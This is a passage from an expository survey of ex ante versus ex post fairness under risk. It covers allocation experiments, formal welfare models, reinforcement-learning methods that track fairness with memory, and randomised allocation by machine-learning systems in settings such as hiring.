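A planner who expects to apply an ex ante rule from scratch after the draw will want to commit in advance. Andreoni and colleagues compare this planner with someone who follows a simpler rule that, when chance has made people unequal, whoever decides next should treat them equally. This person also changes the allocation after the draw, but sees no inconsistency in that and wants to stay free to do it.

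| Way of deciding | Changes the allocation after the draw | Wants to be bound | Instructions if asked before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute choice | No | Indifferent | Keep the first allocation |
| Ex ante rule applied afresh, with foresight | Yes | Yes | Keep the first allocation |
| Simple rule of equal treatment | Yes | No | Split the tickets evenly |

To test whether people want to commit to their choices in advance, the experimenters let 72 subjects make four decisions with a chance to revise, then asked them in four more whether they wanted that chance. Subjects gave it up 41 per cent of the time, kept it 30 per cent and otherwise had no preference. Those who had never revised committed most often, more than 65 per cent of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same choice twice, so the overall figure may not show that many people want protection from their own later choices.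 Those who had twice switched from equal overall chances to an even split committed only 17 per cent of the time and insisted on keeping the option more than half the time.

Before the draw, another 46 subjects gave instructions for what to do if the winning ticket was one of theirs. They asked for an even split 57 per cent of the time and for equal overall chances 16 per cent of the time. These rates were close to those of other subjects, who chose after the draw. Many subjects explained their revisions by writing that they had used the same reasoning as before.

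Andreoni and colleagues conclude that a minority want to bind themselves and that the simple rule is the most common attitude. They do not determine whether subjects overlook the effect on the overall chances or know about it and don't mind. Subjects behaved similarly in an easier task, where they divided the prize money instead of the tickets, so confusion about probabilities is probably not the whole explanation.

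If voters think in the same way, they may undo their own policies. Before anyone is ill, they may be content with a market that offers everyone health insurance at a fair price. Once some people who declined it fall ill, the same voters may want a rule that insurers ignore existing illnesses when setting premiums. But such a rule gives people less reason to buy insurance while they are healthy.

### Sharing chances with a stranger

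The subjects who divided tickets between Kenyan families had nothing to gain themselves. But in a dictator game, one person (the dictator) divides something with a passive recipient, so the dictator has to give something up to be fair. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, had dictators divide chances of winning a prize. In some rounds the two players had separate draws, and in others one player lost if the other won.

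A substantial fraction of dictators shared their chances even when only one player could win. A dislike of unequal results cannot explain this, because one player gets the prize and the other gets nothing, no matter what the dictator does. A dictator who cared only about results and even slightly preferred to win would keep all the chances. But dictators shared less when only one player could win than in the other rounds, which suggests that they also cared about results.

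In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) ran a similar experiment with 76 pairs of students at the University of Maryland. Each dictator divided 100 tokens in several tasks, including the five shown here.

| What the dictator keeps | What the recipient gets | Average tokens given | Dictators who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Money | 21 | 50% |
| Money | A chance of $10 | 16 | 49% |
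| Money | A chance of $5 | 15 | 39% |
| A chance of $10 | The remaining chance of the same $10 | 18 | 57% |
| A chance of $10 | A chance of another $10, in a separate draw | 16 | 54% |

Dictators gave significantly less when they had to give up money to buy the recipient a chance than when they could hand over money directly. A token was worth ten cents on average in every task, so a dictator who compared only expected payments would have given the same number of tokens each time. In the task with a single prize, 43 per cent gave something, whereas a dictator who compared only results would have given nothing. Brock and colleagues conclude that people care about both chances and results. Dictators who gave away more money in the first task also tended to share chances more equally in the others.

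Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also called *Dictating the Risk*, argue that the evidence against a pure concern for chances is weak. They point out that the differences between the most relevant tasks were not significant and that the analysis assumes people are neutral towards risk. A recipient who dislikes risk would value a chance worth ten cents on average at less than ten cents. A dictator who cared only about the recipient's prospects might give less, because each token would do the recipient less good. Freundt and Lange (2017) agree that risk aversion may have a large effect on generosity.

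The two experiments also had different results on whether people share less when only one player can win. In the Maryland experiment, people gave slightly more in that case, although the difference was not significant. There is stronger evidence that many people give up some of their own chance of a prize that cannot be shared.

Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels studied recipients in 2005, in an experiment that Brock and colleagues describe as a set of bargaining games about the trade-off between a fair result and a fair way of reaching it. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, cite the experiment among the evidence that people care about ex ante fairness.

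### Redistribution once the winners are known

Whether people accept unequal results may depend on how the inequality arose. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Just Luck* with a two-stage dictator game. Participants first made choices about risk and then decided how to distribute the money. Many considered only people's initial opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution. Many also treated inequality due to luck differently from inequality due to people's choices. These patterns held both for participants with money at stake and for impartial spectators.

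Formulas for combining utilities do not distinguish luck from choice unless the utilities already reflect the difference. Under the Nash product, for example, someone who chose a gamble and lost has the same claim as someone who lost a gamble that a planner imposed. The participants' attitude fits the view that a past risk counts against the loser only if the loser agreed to it.

*Preference for Equality of Opportunity vs Equality of Outcomes* reports an experiment in the United States in which subjects showed less support for equal results. When there was no risk, almost all of them would accept a less efficient option to make payments equal. Under risk, most would do so to equalise opportunities. But if opportunities were already equal, most would not accept less efficiency to equalise results as well. These subjects would presumably give Adam and Bill the risky medicine, which offers both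 children the same prospects and has the larger total.

### A weighted mix of chances and results

Since neither concern seems enough to explain the data, several economists have combined them. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, ranks a lottery p over lists of people's payoffs x by

V(p) = δU(E[x]) + (1 − δ)E[U(x)].

Here U scores a list of payoffs when there is no risk, E[x] is the list of expected payoffs, and δ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term applies U ex ante and the second applies it ex post.

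Saito's main version describes someone affected by the choice, and takes U from a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With two people, U is the person's own payoff, minus α times any amount by which the other is ahead (envy), minus β times any amount by which the other is behind (guilt).

In Saito's example, a man finds one ticket to the Super Bowl and can keep it secretly or toss a coin for it with his brother. If the ticket is worth 1 and the man has α = 1 and β = 0.6, values that Fehr and Schmidt assume for 30 per cent of people, he scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by keeping the ticket and −1 if his brother gets it. The toss gives each brother an expected payoff of ½, which scores ½ ex ante, but its outcomes score −0.3 on average. The toss is therefore worth 0.5δ − 0.3(1 − δ), so even though the man feels guilty about being ahead, he prefers it to keeping the ticket only if δ, the weight he puts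 on chances, is above 0.875.

A minority of people choose to randomise in a similar case. Saito reports an experiment by Philipp Kircher, Sandra Ludwig and Alvaro Sandroni in which 60 subjects could take a euro, donate it to the Red Cross or let a 50-50 lottery decide. A quarter chose the lottery.

The same mix can describe an impartial planner, because Saito's result also covers some other ways of scoring payoffs, including maximin. The scores in the example of Ann, Bob and the drug, with δ = ½, are as follows.

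| Prospect | Lowest expected utility | Expected lowest utility | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose to Ann | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One dose, by coin | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Two doses or none, by coin | ½ | ½ | **½** |

This planner prefers tossing a coin to giving Ann the dose, and would rather have both people win or lose together than have one win at the other's expense. Neither ex ante nor ex post maximin gives both verdicts, but the mix has the faults of both:

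- **State dominance and independence.** A certain (1, 0.1) scores 0.1, less than the ¼ from tossing for one dose, although its lowest utility is higher however the coin lands. Since independence implies state dominance here, the mix violates both.
- **Ex ante Pareto.** If the single dose were worth 1.2 to whoever won it, Ann and Bob would each expect 0.6 from the toss and ½ from two doses or none. The planner would still choose two doses or none, because the toss would score only 0.3.
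- **Dynamic consistency.** If Ann wins the toss and the planner applies the formula afresh, another toss scores ¼ and giving her the dose scores 0. The same happens with any positive δ.

Saito keeps weaker versions of two of these conditions. Under the first, mixing two prospects with an outcome that is equal for everyone does not change their ranking. Under the second, a prospect that is at least as good both ex ante and ex post is at least as good overall. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) studies people who have such preferences and randomise on purpose, and shows that adding an option can make them more likely to choose one that was already available.

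### Weaker notions of fairness

Fudenberg and Levine prove that even a much weaker concern for chances conflicts with independence. Suppose Ann likes (8, 5), with 8 for herself and 5 for Bob, at least as much as (7, 7). Now suppose a coin toss gives her 1,000 and Bob nothing on heads. She might then prefer (7, 7) on tails, because Bob does so badly on heads. But independence requires her to like the toss with (8, 5) on tails at least as much as the toss with (7, 7) on tails, because heads has the same result in both.

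A single preference of this kind is enough to create the conflict, even if Ann does not want equal chances. Fudenberg and Levine point out that five leading models of fairness, including Fehr and Schmidt's, therefore fail to capture this concern if researchers extend them to risk by averaging the scores of outcomes.

Their second result concerns fairness ex post. No transitive ranking can meet all three of these conditions:

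- In at least one case, Ann prefers a lottery in which she and Bob do well or badly together to one in which their fortunes are opposed.
- Swapping the results of heads and tails makes no difference to her.
- If she prefers one gamble for herself to another when Bob wins on heads, she still prefers it when Bob wins on tails.

Suppose Ann prefers that she and Bob win together. If Bob wins on heads, she would rather win on heads than on tails. By the third condition, she would still rather win on heads if Bob wins on tails. But then exactly one of them would win, which by the second condition she likes less than winning together.

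Any ranking based only on people's expected utilities satisfies the third condition, so it cannot represent Ann's preference. Saito's formula can, because it violates the third condition whenever δ is less than 1. It also violates independence whenever δ is more than 0, provided the person is averse to inequality.

### From people's choices to a planner's

The experiments bear on Diamond's dispute with Harsanyi because they show that many people value equal chances in themselves, or at least will give something up to get them. Subjects who refused the larger prize lost nothing themselves, though, because the money would have gone to a poor family. Most were students deciding about small sums, and few of those who divided tickets for the Kenyan families called themselves strongly conservative. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how patients or taxpayers would judge a lottery for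 a kidney.

The same choices can also fit several theories. Andreoni and colleagues note that people may divide tickets equally because they weight probabilities unevenly, not because they care how expected utility is distributed. The two explanations have different implications in the task with prize money, and the results suggest that each may be true of some people.

A planner can use the data to predict which decisions people will accept. A planner who refuses a second draw should expect complaints even from people who approved of the first. But the popularity of a second draw does not make it fair to family B, whose overall chance falls to ¼. A planner who wants to follow public opinion must also decide which one, because the same people support both equal chances at the start and a plan that makes those chances unequal.

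A more informative experiment would tell subjects, before they revise, how the revision would change each family's overall chance. If most of them then kept their first allocation, the reversals would look like mistakes, and a planner would have less reason to imitate them. If most still split the tickets evenly, they would be rejecting the idea that fairness depends on overall chances. Harsanyi could still reply that they were wrong to care about the draw at all.

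## Learning algorithms that pursue fairness over time

Engineers who train a program to allocate something every day must decide in advance whether earlier results should count, because that decision is part of the formula the program learns to maximise. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its choices to increase its total reward. Most researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the program observes the current state, such as who is waiting and what is available, and takes an action. The state and the action determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

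When the program serves several people, each person gets their own reward at each step. Researchers call this multi-objective reinforcement learning, because the same mathematics covers one person with several goals, such as speed and comfort. A person's return is the sum of their rewards over one run of the task, called an episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may choose at random.

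### Two objectives

If R is the list of people's returns and W is a welfare formula such as the Nash product, the program can maximise either of two quantities:

- W(E[R]), the welfare of expected returns, which applies the formula ex ante;
- E[W(R)], the expected welfare of returns, which applies it ex post.

The ex ante and ex post objectives agree if W is a weighted sum. For other formulas, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, associate the ex ante objective with tasks that repeat often enough for averages to emerge, such as a company's daily processing of many videos, and the ex post objective with tasks where a single run matters, such as a patient's one course of treatment. When fairness is the aim, it also matters whether the same people take part in every episode. If they do, someone who gets nothing in one episode may do well in the next, but if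 each episode affects different people, a good average doesn't help those who got nothing.

Suppose Ann and Bob both want to use a machine that has one free slot a day for two days. Each slot is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and each person's fallback is worth 0.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected returns | Product of expected returns | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coin flip for both days | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
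| A separate flip each day | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | ½ |
| Alternation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | **1** |

The ex ante objective ranks all three policies equally, while the ex post objective ranks alternation highest. But alternation requires information about who had the first slot. If the program's only input is that the slot is free and both people want it, it has to give the slot to Ann with the same probability p on both days. The expected product is then 2p(1 − p), which is never more than ½. The program could use the date if it always gave Ann the first day and Bob the second. If chance decides who gets the first slot, the program needs a record of the result.

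### Why step-by-step optimisation fails

Most reinforcement learning relies on a principle Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. A program can therefore learn what to do in each state without considering how it got there. This builds separability of decision trees into the algorithm. Separability causes no trouble for a weighted sum of returns, because past rewards add the same constant to every option.

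*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) shows how ignoring past rewards can lead to unfair choices under other formulas. Suppose Ann has already received 10 and Bob nothing, and the program can now add either (0, 10) or (5, 5), with Ann's reward listed first. It scores each pair by giving a weight of 0.8 to the smaller number and 0.2 to the larger. If it counts only future rewards, (0, 10) scores 2 and (5, 5) scores 5. If it also counts past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7. A program that ignores the past therefore picks (5, 5), which leaves Ann with 15 and Bob with 5, when it could have given them 10 each.

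Another example shows that the ex ante objective can require randomizing, while the ex post objective can require keeping track of past returns. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice between returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), with Ann's return listed first. The ex post Nash rule selects (4, 4), which no weighted sum would select, while the ex ante rule tosses a coin between the other two. If Ann already has 2 from an earlier step, the ex post rule switches to (1, 9), because the products of the totals are now 11, 24 and 27.

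The remedy for the ex post objective is to make everyone's accumulated rewards part of the state. Kim and colleagues then replace the list of rewards at each step with a single number, the change in welfare that the step produces:

W(totals after the step) − W(totals before the step).

Over an episode these changes add up to the welfare of the final returns, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise their expected sum. In the example with two slots, the reward for the first slot is 0, whoever gets it. The reward for the second is 1 if it goes to the other person and 0 if it goes to the same person again, so the program learns to alternate.

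This does not work for the ex ante objective, because the value of an action depends on what would happen on other branches. The actions leading to (9, 1) and (1, 9) are each worth 9 alone, but the coin toss between them is worth 25, so the program has to optimise the whole policy at once. *FairDICE* (2025) does this for the sum of the logarithms of expected returns, using only a fixed dataset. It searches over how often a policy takes each action in each state. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies and the welfare formula is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a policy that is best only among its neighbours.

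Such a policy is fair only if the program carries it out. If the program optimises again after the coin has selected (9, 1), it will rank another toss above keeping (9, 1), as in Machina's example of the mother. Gustafsson showed that in some tasks repeated optimising lowers everyone's expected return.

Adding accumulated rewards to the state does not solve this problem either, because they record what people got, not the chances they had. In the example with one unit of health and two units of money, once Ann wins the toss for the health, the accumulated rewards are 10 for her and 0 for Bob. A program that multiplies the final totals then gives Bob all the money, as the ex post rule prescribes from the start. The program could keep to the even split that was best ex ante only if it stored what Ann and Bob would have had if Bob had won, as Epstein and Segal's updated weights do.

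### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues combine the ex ante and ex post objectives in a single formula, G(E[F(R)]), where F transforms the returns of each episode and G combines the expected results. The formula is ex ante if F leaves returns unchanged and ex post if G is a plain sum. If both functions are curved, it falls between the two.

They tested the formula on a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers on distant routes, carries one passenger at a time and has 50 steps per episode. Over 100 episodes, the ex post policy served both groups every time, while the ex ante policy served only one randomly chosen group per episode. Halfway through one episode, after the taxi had served the first group three times, the ex post policy switched to the second group and the ex ante policy continued with the first. Intermediate formulas produced a mixture of these patterns.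 In a maze with three objectives, the ex ante policy's returns were higher on average than the ex post policy's but varied much more between episodes.

The taxi's ex post policy maximises the expected sum of logarithms, which does not depend on whether the groups do well or badly together. The same is true of the intermediate formulas, since they average each group's transformed returns separately. Engineers who want to avoid inequality within an episode, as well as variation in each group's returns, would need an F that depends on all the returns jointly, such as the geometric mean. The method also needs a lot of data, because a fixed record of past decisions must cover each situation in combination with the different totals people might have reached by then. Many records will not cover all these combinations.

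Siddique and colleagues trained a single network to produce a range of policies for users with different priorities. They compared a version without memory, one that remembers accumulated rewards, and one that remembers them and also chooses at random. The tasks were managing sea otters and the abalones they eat, gathering three kinds of resource, and advertising seven products. All three versions had higher welfare scores than existing methods. In the otter task, memory raised the score and randomness raised it further. The theorems are weaker than these results. They establish only that a policy with memory can do at least as well as one without, which must be true because a policy can ignore its memory.

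Memory becomes a burden in long tasks. The totals keep growing, so the program keeps meeting states unlike those it has learned from. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades. At each step, the program multiplies a person's old total by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and adds the latest reward:

Zₜ = γZₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

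If no reward is larger than u, the discounted total never exceeds u/(1 − γ), however long the task lasts. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 10u, and a reward's weight halves with about every seven steps of delay. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100u, and halving takes about 69 steps.

In one experiment, a program allocated two indivisible items among ten people at each step. Two of the people always had a high need for the items, so a program that maximised only total benefit would keep favouring them. Episodes lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps.

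| What the program stores | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | High inequality at every length |
| Full totals | Low inequality up to about 500 steps, but no better than storing nothing at 10,000 |
| Fading totals | Successful learning at every length, with a suitable γ |

A γ of 0.9 was enough for the Nash product. Maximin needed a longer memory (γ = 0.99) because most allocations do not change the worst-off person's position, so the program learns little from them.

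The experiment shows that full totals are hard to learn from, at least for the standard algorithm Kumar and Yeoh used. Long memories may still work, because a maximin program needs only each person's lead over whoever is worst off, and these leads stay small as long as the program treats people fairly.

Forgetting also changes what counts as fair. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and then Bob joins. A program that keeps full totals gives Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice, who took nothing from him. With a fading memory, this period is shorter and engineers don't have to choose when the account starts. But every disadvantage then fades, whatever its cause. If the program decides once a day with γ = 0.9, a loss from a month ago has about 4 per cent of its original weight, whether Bob suffered it because he had not yet arrived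 or because the program had wronged him. Kumar and Yeoh cite evidence that people forgive old wrongs more readily than new ones, which is a reason to expect people to accept a fading memory, though the victims of an old wrong may disagree.

Mertens and colleagues argue that a program may have to consider several timescales at once. In their example, three workers of different skill share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. Harm rises steeply at a dose of around 25 in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled worker receives 17.5 a day from the worst task, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 over 30 days. Rotating the task spreads the total, but the other workers receive 28 or 56 on the days they do it. A program must therefore check both daily doses and monthly totals to detect both kinds of harm. Existing methods apply the welfare formula to single steps, whole episodes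 or averages over many episodes, and Mertens and colleagues see the lack of a method that does all three as a gap.

### Earlier work on memory and fairness

Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) drew attention to the ex post objective in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They chose it so that a policy that is fair on average but unfair in every episode would not count as fair.

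They also showed how badly a program without memory can do. Suppose one of n people, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The program must then pick one person to leave out, and everyone else receives 1. A program that stores the first result leaves out the person who was already rewarded, so everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash product is 1. A program that does not store it picks that person with probability 1/n, and otherwise somebody ends up with nothing and the product is 0. Its expected Nash product is 1/n, which approaches zero as the group grows.

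Fan and colleagues' algorithm learns how much future reward each person can expect from each action. It adds these amounts to the rewards people already have and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. In simulated taxi and resource-gathering tasks, it achieved higher Nash welfare than optimizing a weighted sum of rewards, rotating among policies that each served one objective, or running the same algorithm without the accumulated rewards. They prove that the learned values converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

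In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) ask when to measure fairness, as well as what to remember. Suppose two countries will each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Each country gets the same total under both plans, but under the first, country B has no vaccine for two months. With doses counted in units of 10,000, the Nash products at the end of each month are as follows.

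| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A first | 0 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Both every month | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | **30** |

A program that measures fairness only at the end ranks the plans equally. Alamdari and colleagues call this long-term fairness, and distinguish it from periodic fairness, measured at regular intervals, and anytime fairness, measured at every step. A program could add up the scores from different times, as in the table, or take the lowest, which would be maximin applied to moments instead of people. But both methods lose information about who was ahead. If Ann is behind in January and Bob in February, the two bad scores might represent a fair exchange. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also consider formulas that first add up each person's advantage or disadvantage over time.

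They prove that a finite memory can track a measure of how well people are doing only if the measure takes finitely many values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can compute it from the history. Running totals with no upper limit don't meet this condition, though a program can still store them in a short task. To speed up learning, their algorithm reuses each experience. For example, after giving a doughnut to one of five customers, it also calculates what the same action would have achieved if the customers had started with different totals. In simulations of handing out doughnuts and bank loans, this gave fairer results than other ways of learning with a memory.

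### Hard computations and false reports

The ex post objective can be much harder to optimise than the ex ante one. Fan and colleagues consider a program that gives out a series of indivisible items, one at a time, to people who value them differently. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can always come arbitrarily close to maximising the Nash product of what people end up with, even when nothing is uncertain. Adding accumulated rewards to the state does not avoid this difficulty, because the number of possible totals can become enormous. With 30 items and two people, there are more than a billion ways to divide the items. The ex ante version is easier because the program can divide the chance of getting each item among people, and does not have to find a good division of whole items.

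*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* finds a similar advantage when people may lie. Suppose the planner of the clinic on the mile-long road asks Ann and Bob where they live and builds at the midpoint of their answers. Ann can then bring the clinic to her door by claiming to live a mile further out than she does. The paper therefore considers only truthful methods, under which nobody can shorten their own expected journey by lying. It compares the longest journey under each method with the lowest maximum that a planner who knew every address could achieve.

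On a line, a planner can choose the leftmost or the rightmost reported address with equal probability. Everyone's expected journey is then half the distance between the two ends, because anyone closer to one end is further from the other by the same amount. No method can make the largest expected journey shorter than this, so ex ante the planner loses nothing by requiring truthfulness. Ex post, the longest journey under this lottery is twice as long as it would be if the planner chose the midpoint. The lowest ratio a truthful method can achieve for the expected longest journey is 1.5, which the planner can reach by choosing each end with probability ¼ and the midpoint with probability ½.

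| Where people live | Best possible ratio, ex ante | Best possible ratio, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| On a plane | Between 1.09 and 1.598 | Between 1.605 and 2 |
| In a space of very many dimensions | Close to 2 | Close to 2 |

A planner can always achieve a ratio of 2 by building at the address of one person picked in advance, though this is clearly unfair. The last row therefore shows that lotteries barely help in a space of many dimensions. This also matters beyond clinics, because the dimensions can represent political issues on which a group wants to compromise. The ex ante ratios are lower partly because the ex ante standard is easier to meet, since the largest expected distance is never more than the expected largest distance. For someone who cares about the journeys people actually make, the lower ratios are therefore not a reason to prefer the ex ante standard.

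### When people disagree about probabilities

The rules above require memory because they favor equality. A planner who adds up utilities may also need memory if people disagree about probabilities or discount the future at different rates.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, imagines two people, companies or countries that share a powerful machine but have different beliefs. Suppose the machine will learn tomorrow whether it has rained and then divide some food between Ann and Bob. All of the food is worth 1 to either of them, and half is worth 0.6. Ann thinks the probability of rain is 0.9, and Bob thinks it is 0.1.

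| Plan | What Ann expects | What Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the food in any weather | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All to Ann if it rains, all to Bob if it stays dry | **0.9** | **0.9** |

Both prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the weather. But a machine that gives their utilities fixed, equal weights will split the food once it knows the weather, because splitting gives a total utility of 1.2 instead of 1. Using fixed weights, in line with Harsanyi's theorem, therefore leads to a plan that both people consider worse.

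Critch proves that a policy avoids such losses only if it shifts weight towards people whose beliefs predict what the machine observes. The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to the observation. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and it rains, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Ann all the food then scores 0.9 and splitting it scores 0.6, so the machine gives Ann all the food, as the bet requires.

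The proof uses an imaginary machine that serves only one of the two people, chosen at random, with the choice hidden from it. With a probability equal to Ann's weight, the world works as Ann believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise it works as Bob believes and only his counts. The expected payoff of any policy in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum of the utilities Ann and Bob each expect from it. A policy that cannot be improved for one person without harming the other must therefore be optimal for some pair of starting weights. As the imaginary machine gathers evidence, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that it is serving Ann. The real machine's weights have to change in the same way.

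Hayashi's weighted sums contain the same adjustment. It can become drastic over time. Three independent events like the rain would turn equal weights into a ratio of 729 to 1. The machine would then give Bob's welfare almost no weight, only because he was a poor forecaster.

This is also a case of what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, because the bet lowers the total from 1.2 to 1 whatever the weather. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* makes the related objection that if the machine knows more than its users do, settling their bets leads to a worse result for the group, so it would be better to combine their probabilities first. In Critch's favour, Ann and Bob in the model know each other's beliefs, still disagree and choose the policy themselves, so Bob is more like a gambler than like someone on whom a planner has imposed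 a risk. Critch also has a practical aim. If two countries can't agree on how to share a machine, each may build its own, and a policy that lets both expect to do well makes sharing more attractive.

### When people discount the future differently

*Consistent Aggregation* shows that the weights on people's utilities must also change over time if some people are more patient than others. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor measures patience. With a daily factor of 0.9, a reward counts for 90 per cent as much if it comes a day later.

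The paper's example has two objectives, play and work, which could equally belong to two people who share a robot. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first person, whose discount factor is 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, whose discount factor is 0.9. The robot adds the two values.

| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | **3.20** |
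| Play for two days, then work | 3.18 |

The robot plays on the first day and plans to work from then on. But on the second day it faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it plays again. It never starts work, which is the worst plan in the table.

The theorem generalises the example. Suppose each person's ranking satisfies the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and discount factors can differ. Then no combined ranking can meet the same conditions and Pareto indifference if every person's preferences affect it and it depends only on the current state. Harsanyi's theorem requires the weights on people's values to be the same in every state. With fixed weights, the combined ranking has to discount the future at each person's rate when only that person's rewards are at stake, which is possible only if the rates are equal.

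The robot can avoid the trap by reducing the impatient person's weight as time passes. On the first day, the robot gives a day of play tomorrow a weight of 0.5 and a day of work tomorrow a weight of 0.9. If it keeps this ratio on the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.28, which is less than the 0.3 from work, so it starts work as planned. It only has to store the number of days that have passed or the current weights.

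This consistency disadvantages the impatient person, whose relative weight falls to about 0.3 per cent after ten days. That may be acceptable if the person agreed to the plan at the start. It is harder to defend if the robot serves successive generations, since people born later would have little influence merely because their predecessors were impatient. *Consistent Aggregation* therefore also proposes a way of discounting that gives up some dynamic consistency to treat generations more fairly.

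### An assistant without memory

Fan and colleagues mention an AI assistant that shops for a household whose members like different desserts. To treat them fairly, it has to consider who got their favourite in previous weeks. Suppose the assistant has no record of earlier sessions, and that Ann and Bob each want their own favourite every week.

If the assistant always responds to the same request in the same way, it might buy Ann's favourite every week. It could toss a coin instead, which gives both people equal prospects. But over ten weeks there is about a one-in-three chance that one of them will get their favourite at least seven times. The assistant never observes this imbalance, so it cannot correct it. Alternating between the two favourites would give each person theirs in exactly five weeks.

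Bob can also get around the coin toss. If he loses, he can open a new session and ask again, and the assistant will toss again because it has no record of the first toss. The mother in Machina's example, by contrast, can tell Benjamin that he has already had his chance.

An assistant that adds up utilities also has problems if it resets everyone's weights at the start of each session. It cannot settle the bet on the rain, because it will split the food as if there had been no bet. It will also put off the work every day, because it treats each session as the first day of a new plan.

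Preventing all this requires little information. For the desserts, an ex post rule needs only a count of how often each person has had their favourite. The bet and the work require the current weights, one number per person. An ex ante rule also needs a record of the chances each person had.

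## Lotteries run by AI systems

When the same people come back every week, an AI system can treat them fairly by letting them take turns. But many allocations happen only once. There is one kidney or one vacancy, and the people who miss out may never apply again. Programs that handle such cases usually score each candidate and pick the one with the highest score. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that these programs should often draw lots instead.

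### Scores that are only estimates

Jain and colleagues favour lotteries in which stronger claims get better odds, partly because of Broome's theory of claims. They also argue that a program's scores are uncertain, because it estimates the strength of a claim from what happened to other people with similar records, and similar people often turn out differently. In a standard dataset for predicting incomes, 95 per cent of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. Several models can also be equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person, so that person's result depends on which model somebody happened to train.

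To allow for this, Jain and colleagues train 11 versions of a model on different random samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 versions select gets a place. A lottery decides the remaining places, and a person's odds depend on how many versions selected them. They tested the method on Swiss records from 2003. The aim was to offer job-search help and training to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, and there were places for a quarter of the people. The last two columns give the share of those selected who did stay unemployed that long.

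| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | Correct without a lottery | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery, because a planner who only wanted to be right as often as possible would still pick the highest estimates. But it does mean that a lottery sacrifices little accuracy. With the random forest, chance decided almost a third of the places, with a loss of 0.2 percentage points.

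### Ten employers and one model

Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer interviews 25 of them. If all ten use the same model to choose, they interview the same 25 people. If each draws lots separately, an applicant's chance of missing every interview is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent.

| | One shared model | Ten separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 250 | 250 |
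| People with no interview | 75 | About 6 |
| People with no job | 90 | 90 |

Applicants who have no idea how the model will score them expect 2.5 interviews each under either system. A rule based on expected numbers of interviews therefore ranks the two equally, while an egalitarian ex post rule ranks the separate draws higher. The draws have to be separate because a single lottery that picked 25 people for all ten employers would again leave 75 without an interview.

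Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used models from one company, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. On average, the models rejected about 42 per cent of applications. If the decisions had been independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected from all of them, as would about 0.02 per cent of those who applied to ten. The actual figures were 10 per cent and 4 per cent.

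Some of this excess might have occurred without a shared supplier, because a weak applicant is likely to be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of the applicants' quality. They compared their results with an experiment that sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that would lead separate employers to reject the same people.

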